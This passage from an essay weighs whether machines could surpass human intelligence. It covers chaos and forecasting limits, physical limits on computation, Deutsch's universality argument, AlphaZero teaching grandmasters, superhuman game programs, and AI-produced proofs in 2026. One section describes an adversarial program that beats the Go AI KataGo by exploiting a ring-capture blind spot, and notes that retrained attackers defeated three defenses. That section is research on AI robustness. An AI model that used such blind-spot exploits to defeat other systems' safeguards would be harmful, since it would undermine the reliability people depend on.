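
e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, after 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days, where e₀ is the error in measuring today's weather. Measuring a thousand times more accurately keeps the forecast useful for another 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days. To gain an extra year, we would have to measure the weather about 10⁵⁵ times more accurately.

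The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual gusts, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If observing features half as large adds one day, halving the size again adds 0.63 of a day, and each further halving adds 0.63 times the previous gain. The total gain can never exceed about 2.7 days, however fine the measurements. Such reasoning led meteorologists to think that day-by-day forecasts could never be useful beyond about two weeks.

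In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested that limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind had trained on decades of past weather. They slightly adjusted the recorded starting conditions until GraphCast's forecasts matched what had happened next. The errors in ten-day forecasts fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts were still useful after more than 30 days. This suggests that the two-week limit may be partly due to imperfect knowledge of the starting conditions.

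But it isn't a usable forecasting method, because the researchers had to know the later weather to find the right adjustments. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, errors fell by no more than 21 per cent. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If GraphCast has the same defect, its results would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

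The exact limit on weather prediction is uncertain, but it is not far beyond what the best forecasting centres already achieve, with useful forecasts about ten days ahead. A superintelligence might therefore be able to predict the weather only a few weeks further ahead than we can. Humans are as unable as mice to predict next month's weather, but they can prepare for it by building houses with roofs. Much of what intelligence achieves comes from preparing for several possible outcomes, or from knowing the odds, as a casino does.

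An intelligent system can also take advantage of chaos. When small disturbances have large effects, a small push at the right moment can greatly change what happens later. In the 1980s NASA was able to send a probe called ISEE-3 to a comet with a little leftover fuel because the probe's path near the Earth and Moon was so sensitive to small changes. Steering this way requires good short-term predictions and frequent corrections, and a faster, better-informed mind would be better at both.

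### Speed, energy and matter

Physics limits how fast a mind can think and how much energy it needs. Human brains are a long way from these limits in several respects:

| | Human brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres | Up to 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, the speed of light | 3 million |
| Switching rate | At most about 1,000 times a second | About 3 × 10⁹ times a second | 3 million |
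| Power | 20 watts | 100 million watts for a large data centre | 5 million |

A signal in a fast nerve fibre takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does, although signals in real cables travel somewhat slower than light.

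These ratios show that the speed of human thought reflects the materials available to evolution, not a law of physics. They don't mean that a machine would think three million times faster. Billions of neurons work at the same time, so a processor may need a very large number of steps to do what a brain does in one. By Chalmers's criteria, speed alone would not make a machine superintelligent either.

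Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device using 20 watts at that temperature, as the brain does, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, so it is hard to say how close it is to this limit. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating the amount. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. If each operation erases a thousand bits, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do the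 work of about 7,000 brains on the lower estimate, but would need about 3,000 watts to match a single brain on the higher one.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second but uses 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. This is a reason to expect machine intelligence to be expensive to run, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence must stop at our level, because a data centre can use far more power than a brain. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

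The ultimate limit is far higher. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the fastest computer that quantum mechanics would allow. A system with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter went into computing, E would be mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of plasma at around a billion degrees, so nobody is going to build it. But the calculation shows how fast the basic laws of physics would allow a computer to be.

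Practical limits could still matter long before that. In the earlier series of machines, each generation needs twice the resources of the last. If the first uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 49th would need about 3 × 10²⁹, which is far below Lloyd's limit for one kilogram. But if each operation erased a thousand bits, even a perfectly efficient computer of the ordinary kind would need more than 800 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the world's present electricity supply. With today's chips, it would need more than 50,000 times the world's supply. Whether physics stops such a series in practice depends on how quickly the resources needed for each improvement rise, and on how much of that rise better designs can avoid.

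## Whether a greater mind would differ from ours in kind or only in speed and memory

The laws of physics allow a machine to be much faster than a brain and to store much more. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks these are the only basic ways any mind could surpass ours. If he is right, a person with enough time and memory could understand anything a superintelligence could. Chalmers's mouse example suggests a deeper difference, because a mouse could not learn algebra however much time it had.

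### People as universal explainers

Deutsch made this claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply that computers can make up for a lack of speed and memory, as pencil and paper long have. If our brains lack something that no such aid could supply, he argues, then Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

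Deutsch gave a fuller version of this argument in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview. He argues that a brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory. If another being had a special part of its brain for a kind of mathematical insight that we lack, that part would communicate with the rest of its brain through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals and deliver them to a human brain, giving a person the missing ability. Deutsch concludes that people and human-level AI have the same range.

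Deutsch argues that human-level AI is possible because computers are universal, so some program must have general intelligence. This supports Chalmers's equivalence premise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

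### Truths that might be closed to us

The philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky took Rees's side. McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it there. He thought human minds were closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We can observe experiences by looking inward and neurons by studying a brain, but he argued that neither method, nor any other faculty we have, would reveal the link between them. Chomsky separated problems, which we can hope to solve, from mysteries, which we can't. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Since our brains also evolved, he saw no reason to think they would be free of such limits.

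In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett answered that the comparison with other animals was misleading because people do not think with their brains alone. Language lets them state a question precisely and pass a partial answer on to someone else. They also use mathematics, diagrams and computers, and they work in groups that can understand things no single member does. In an earlier book he had pointed out that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons because it can't grasp the question, whereas we understand the questions McGinn considers hopeless well enough to be puzzled by them.

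This is a good reason not to infer our limits from a rat's. But it shows only that our limits lie beyond those of an unaided brain, not that we have none. If there were questions we couldn't formulate, we wouldn't notice that they were missing. A single mind that grasped all of something a thousand specialists understand only collectively would also have an advantage over each of them.

If McGinn is right about cognitive closure, there could be greater minds that differ from ours in kind. Closure would not stop people from building one, since developers already train networks whose workings they don't understand. McGinn's view is therefore no obstacle to superintelligence, though Deutsch's might be.

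### What universality leaves out

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that no program could be more than a general intelligence, because no program can exceed a universal Turing machine. Hassabis made a similar comparison when he defended the idea that human intelligence is general. But Deutsch himself remarked that, by this standard, the chip in his washing machine is universal too. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that a universal machine could do everything a person does only with arbitrary amounts of time and computing power. Deutsch thought such a machine would mainly lack knowledge.

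The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why being able to compute something in principle is a weak condition. If two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits, a machine like Block's, which looks up stored replies, could imitate one of them perfectly with a finite table. But the table might need 2 to the power of 10²⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

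Aaronson thinks differences in the amount of computation needed can be so large that we should treat them as differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length. He also cites a 1956 letter in which Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find a proof of n symbols, if there is one. Trying every string of n binary symbols takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰¹ when n is 1,000. A method that took n² steps would need only a million. Gödel wrote that such a method would let machines replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Yet both methods would eventually find the same proofs, so they are equivalent in a theory that covers only what is computable.

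Most experts doubt that a fast method exists for finding every proof. But human mathematicians don't try every possible string of symbols. They find proofs by knowing where to look, and some are much better at this than others. A machine might be better still, and this advantage would not come from speed or memory. Extra speed would not make up for lacking this skill, because faster machines help little when each added symbol doubles the work.

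Deutsch could reply that knowing where to look is knowledge, and that people can acquire any knowledge. That may be true, but his argument from hardware doesn't establish it. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of a superintelligent program. If the program used 10¹⁵ operations in one second, someone who did one operation a second would take about 32 million years, and might still not understand the result. One commenter on the forum post compared this to Searle's rule book for Chinese.

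The charge of supernaturalism is even weaker. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. In the same way, a theory could be beyond human understanding and still explain part of the world to a mind that could grasp it.

### Whether the mouse comparison survives

Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees are a poor guide because they don't create explanations at all. Biological evolution can only improve a design by small changes that each leave the animal alive. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch says that people can skip these intermediate steps because they can think of any idea and then criticise it. An engineer who wonders about making wings out of paper can reject the idea without crashing an aeroplane. On this view, the ability to explain arrived in one jump, and there is no higher level above it.

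He is more cautious about this than his conclusion suggests. In the 2011 book, he calls it "my guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. He allows that other levels of universality could exist, and only "tentatively" assumes that a person's various abilities arise together. In 2024 he told Naval that nobody can prove anything about general AI without a theory of what it is.

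Deutsch's account of the difference between apes and people also supports Chalmers. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone could make the right intricate changes to its neurons. He thinks the ape's smaller memory would be enough and that it lacks only the right program. But if a change of program can make that much difference, we need a reason to believe that no further change could make a similar difference to us.

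Patel asked Deutsch about differences among people. One survey found that more than a fifth of American adults can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said that such people, unless they have brain damage, could learn quantum computing if they wanted to and acquired the necessary culture. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up apart have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that differences in intelligence come from people's brains. Deutsch replied that some unknown feature of how adults treat the twins might explain the correlation. This is hard to believe without evidence of what the feature is. But even if Deutsch is right, software alone would account for the gap between people who struggle with a form and those who invent a new science, and engineers can rewrite and copy a machine's software far more easily than a school can change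 a person's.

Chalmers can accept most of Deutsch's position anyway. His definition doesn't require a superintelligence to have thoughts we can't understand. And if people added enough hardware to keep up with one, as Deutsch proposes, they would be superintelligences themselves by Chalmers's rule for brain implants. Deutsch's view would rule out the suggestion that we could no more follow a superintelligence's ideas than a mouse can follow ours. We might be able to follow them if it explained them slowly enough.

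### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group in many fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

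Bostrom argues that any of these could eventually build the others, but that quality would make it possible to solve some problems that the other two could not solve directly. The writer Vernor Vinge made the point in 1993 by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. If Deutsch is right, the example doesn't apply to us, because human minds, unlike dogs' minds, can keep inventing new ideas.

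Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Even if minds could not get much better than ours, he thinks this being's speed would put it as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, if not mice. The gap would be wider if hundreds of greater-than-human AIs replaced the geniuses.

To do the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second, a team of the same size would have to think about 158 million times as fast. At a speed-up of three million, the ratio of the speed of light to that of the fastest nerve signals, the work would take 53 seconds, which is just as impressive. But most of the project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not replace. If only a tenth of the five years went on building and experiments that could not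 be sped up, the project would still take six months. Pinker and Deutsch agreed in their conversation with Walker that knowledge depends on experiments, which take time however fast one thinks.

The example is therefore most convincing for work that needs only thought, such as mathematics or programming. A being that did five years' work every second would do more than 400,000 years' work in a day. But by Chalmers's own rule about speed, this being might not qualify as a superintelligence. Hutter thinks it is hard to draw a line between speed and intelligence. Chalmers replies that we can probably separate gains in speed from gains in method, and then decide which to call intelligence.

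Collective intelligence has already grown a great deal. Hanson argued in the 2012 symposium that culture and rising IQ scores would eventually produce superintelligence without any AI, and that this made Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting. Chalmers answered that the process would take too long. At three points a decade, average IQ would rise by 90 points in 300 years. The average person might then surpass today's most intelligent people, but would not be as far above us as we are above mice. A population of AIs could grow much faster, because people can copy programs. Deutsch pointed out to Naval that two copies on the same computer would each get half the memory and half the processing time. This limits how fast the population could grow, but not its eventual size.

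A difference in kind matters less than it first appears. Speed and numbers could produce much of what makes superintelligence important, and better methods could supply the rest, even if people could learn all of those methods.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn new concepts from a superhuman system. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that AlphaZero's network contains many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

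The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play the program chose with lines it had searched and rejected. At each step of a line, the network's internal values form a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list, v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that v·z (the sum of the products of matching numbers) was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected ones. They treated each such v as a candidate concept.

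Fewer than 1.8 per cent of the candidate concepts passed both of the researchers' tests. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest.

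Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
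| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move from Black, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "not natural" but could see why they worked.

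The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, or that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves. If the improvement is real, it supports Deutsch, because human experts could learn some of the knowledge behind superhuman play with a little study.

The study doesn't show that humans can learn everything the chess program knows. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker program, and their method could find only concepts that a single list of numbers can represent. The candidates they discarded aren't evidence that some concepts are beyond human understanding, since many probably applied to only one position or had no meaning. The researchers also struggled to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common, so the grandmasters had to learn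 from examples instead of an explanation.

Even after studying the solutions, some of the world's best players missed more than half of the moves AlphaZero found. They also knew that each position was a puzzle with something to discover, a hint players don't get during a game.

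## Evidence from machines that outperform the best humans

AlphaZero is one of many programs that play a game better than any person. Chess players measure such a lead in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2,882 in 2014 is the highest any person has reached. The leading chess program, Stockfish, is rated about 3,650 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers calculate from games between programs. With a lead of about 768 points, Stockfish should score 0.988 per game against Carlsen at his peak. In a hundred games, Carlsen could expect two or three draws and no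 wins.

The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because Carlsen earned his against people, Stockfish earned its against programs, and too few games connect the two groups to put them on one scale. In 2005, in one of the last serious matches between a top human player and a computer, Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, drew one game and lost five to a computer called Hydra. Today's Stockfish is much stronger than Hydra was.

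Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Programmers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, the best programs may be close to perfect, since they draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from lopsided ones. A perfect player that won one game in ten against Stockfish and drew the rest would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. The highest possible rating may therefore be only slightly above that of the best programs, but it would still be roughly 800 points above the best person's.

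In Go, too, the best human play fell well short of what was possible. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games and beat that version of AlphaGo by a hundred games to none.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays at a superhuman level. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo form a ring around some of its stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save it from capture.

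Amateurs can easily beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned its trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked Go program, without computer help during play. In a follow-up, the researchers tested three defenses against such attacks, and newly trained attackers defeated all three.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat a program built to attack KataGo, and that program beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle because they rank every player on a single scale. KataGo's rating predicts its results against opponents trying to play good Go, but not against an opponent that has searched for its worst mistake.

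When a machine beats the best humans at a game, it shows that human performance is not the limit for that task, even if people have studied it for centuries. This directly supports Chalmers's claim that humans are not at the top, but only one task at a time. Games also suit machines unusually well because the rules are exact, a program can easily play itself millions of times, and the result is always clear.

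### Open problems in mathematics

A chess program outperforms people at something they already do, while a program that solves an open problem in mathematics produces a result that nobody had managed to produce. AI reached this point quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60 per cent.

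On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had tried, all from one unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that a solution took, on average, as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), describes how people supplied a single prompt for most problems, telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

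OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Slopocalypse* that the papers were a disorganised mess and that some of the proofs were wrong. But 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check every step. Even if we counted only those, the model would have solved, usually after one request, about 3 per cent of a list of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

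**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is exactly ½. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that count is too high by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, and it never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

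Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He developed it with an internal version of Claude, and it also covers a wider family of functions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Within a day, volunteers confirmed it with several independent checking programs. Two of these programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

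Alpöge contributed mainly by steering the work towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

A mathematician working without AI may also have solved the problem. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, Claude was ahead of nearly all mathematicians on this problem, but not Masullo.

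Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns long lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number p. If one set of values satisfies every equation, we can find it easily by choosing a value for one unknown and working out the others in turn. But if the best set satisfies only 99 per cent of the equations, we can't tell which ones are bad, and using a bad one makes every value we work out from it wrong. Khot conjectured that in this case, if p is large enough, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1 per cent of the equations.

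This has consequences for many practical problems. For instance, an existing method can divide any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Because the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP. This limit applies to the AI that proved the conjecture as well as to people.

The proof was part of OpenAI's October release. People had posed the problem, worked out the general plan of a proof, and identified the obstacle to completing it. The plan needed a way to encode a solution so that a few spot checks would reveal errors. The two standard codes were not good enough, so the AI invented a new one. The computer-checked version came with a write-up that even specialists found hard to read. Aaronson (2026) describes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz,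 spent weeks studying the proof with Khot, other experts and GPT-6 Astra. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

**Linear programming.** Working out how much of each product a factory should make, given limited materials and labour, is a linear programming problem. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that an efficient method exists, but the number of steps he could guarantee rises with the number of digits in the data. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale included finding a method without this defect in a list of problems for the next century. In November 2026 OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization.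 OpenAI's AI produced the solution after people had posed the problem and built up decades of partial results.

**Minimum spanning trees.** A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a region. Any method of finding it has to look at each possible cable at least once, so the fastest possible method takes time proportional to the number of cables. A method from 1995 achieved this by making random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method without random choices that came within a factor of five of this time for any network that could physically exist. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that extra factor, still without random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to check, simplify and clarify them. The practical gain is small, but many specialists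 had tried to find such a method and failed.

These four results differ in how independently the AI worked. Alpöge worked with Claude for weeks, whereas a short prompt was enough for most of the October problems. People did not supply the decisive technical idea in any of the four, but they chose every problem, and the proofs relied on a large body of human mathematics. Some of the credit is also disputed. OpenAI announced in September that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing, which OpenAI denied.

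### Proofs without understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. One of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it required new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" answers will overwhelm this process.

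Their complaint is mainly about what happens to human mathematicians, so it doesn't count against the machines' ability. A correct proof is just as great a feat even if nobody has understood it yet. James Maynard, who signed the declaration, said no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he was still "super excited" that the problem had been solved.

But solving problems may be a poor proxy for insight in machines, even if it is a good one in people. An AI might solve a problem by combining known techniques on a scale no person could manage, without finding a new idea. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this proof used many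 things people had "toyed with" but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. The new code in the Unique Games proof is also a new idea by any ordinary standard, and Moshkovitz can explain it to other specialists on a whiteboard.

Some of the results also contradicted experts' expectations. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. The model found a method that takes roughly e^(n/√log n) steps for a puzzle with n variables. The method is still very slow, but its running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

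Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces.

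Dennett expected something similar. In Brockman's transcript, he says that scientists are "making oracles and trusting them", sometimes with a proof that the oracle is trustworthy. He also says that understanding will belong to teams instead of individuals, and that this might mean the end of the Nobel Prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

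### Work that a computer can't mark

Mathematics is far from typical of what people use their intelligence for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers more ordinary work, with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's.

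In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But Anthropic's best public model still failed on most of the projects in the same month that the company's AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

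Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A simple calculation shows why verification matters. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If a program such as Lean can check the solutions, the developer has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding a correct one in 300 attempts. Without such a program, the developer has 300 candidates, about three of them correct, and no easy way to tell which.

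Verification also helps in training, because a model can practise on problems with checkable answers and learn from its mistakes without any person knowing the answer in advance. But nobody can automatically check whether an architect's drawings suit the client. Developers can ask people to judge the drawings, but this is slow and expensive, and it gets less reliable as the designs improve. A judge can usually tell whether a design is as good as a professional's, but may not be able to tell whether it is better than anything a professional could do.

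The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation. A score of 100 per cent would mean that an AI had matched the freelancers who did the original jobs, not that it had surpassed the best architect or animator. The rapid rise in scores is therefore good evidence that open-ended work is within reach of machines, but it reveals little about how far they can surpass people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. The gap between AI's stronger and weaker abilities can widen while both improve, and the weaker ones have improved very fast on the Remote Labor Index. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The freelance results make this extreme version unlikely,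 but they are consistent with a milder one, in which machines get far ahead of people wherever results can be checked and stay near the level of good professionals elsewhere.

### The forecasts of 2019

Chalmers said in Brooklyn that AI with general human-level intelligence was "not happening in the next twenty years", though it might come this century, and that superintelligence would not come in twenty or fifty years. The first forecast runs until March 2039 and the second until 2069.

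Whether the first forecast has already failed depends on what counts as human-level. Chalmers's 2010 definition requires a system at least as intelligent as an average person. An average person can't prove theorems, write much software or animate a film, and could do very few of the freelance projects without training. If we judge by the whole range of intellectual work that people do on a computer, the best models of late 2026 are above the average person, and the forecast failed with more than 12 years left to run. If a human-level system has to match an average person at everything, the forecast still stands, because the best models still make occasional mistakes on questions that are easy for people. In Brooklyn, Chalmers also specified a human-level ability to design AI, which is far beyond the average person.

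On either reading, he underestimated the pace of progress. He told the audience not to exaggerate how far AI had got, and said it was nowhere near general human intelligence. This was a fair description of the systems of 2019 but a poor guide to how much would change in the next eight years. The record so far can't refute his forecast about superintelligence, but it has weakened one reason for it, which was that he expected even the first step to take more than twenty years.

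Dennett gave no date, but he said that people who thought truly autonomous AI was coming soon were "just wrong", because "orders of magnitude of difficulty stand in the way". He meant agents with goals of their own that develop by learning and evolution, outside our control, not superintelligence as such. He estimated that turning Watson into such an agent would take many person-centuries of work, and said that nobody knew how to do it.

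That is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since a company with 5,000 employees does fifty person-centuries of work every year. Developers also used machine learning instead of starting from Watson. Agents like OpenAI's Dots are already far beyond the pattern-finders Dennett described. But they are not the conscious, responsible agents he had in mind, and he could have said that the hardest part was still to come. His claim about difficulty looks wrong for competent agents that pursue goals and is untested for conscious ones.

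### Whether greater-than-human AI already exists

Whether any present system is more intelligent than the most intelligent human depends on how we compare intelligence.

If we compare only the ability to prove theorems, the answer is probably yes. No mathematician has ever solved hundreds of open problems, from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, in a few weeks. Some of this is only speed, which Chalmers doesn't count. Aaronson believes people would very likely have proved one of the conjectures named after him, about the limits of quantum computers, given some more years. But many of the best mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, and it isn't plausible that Claude reasoned exactly as they did and merely finished sooner.

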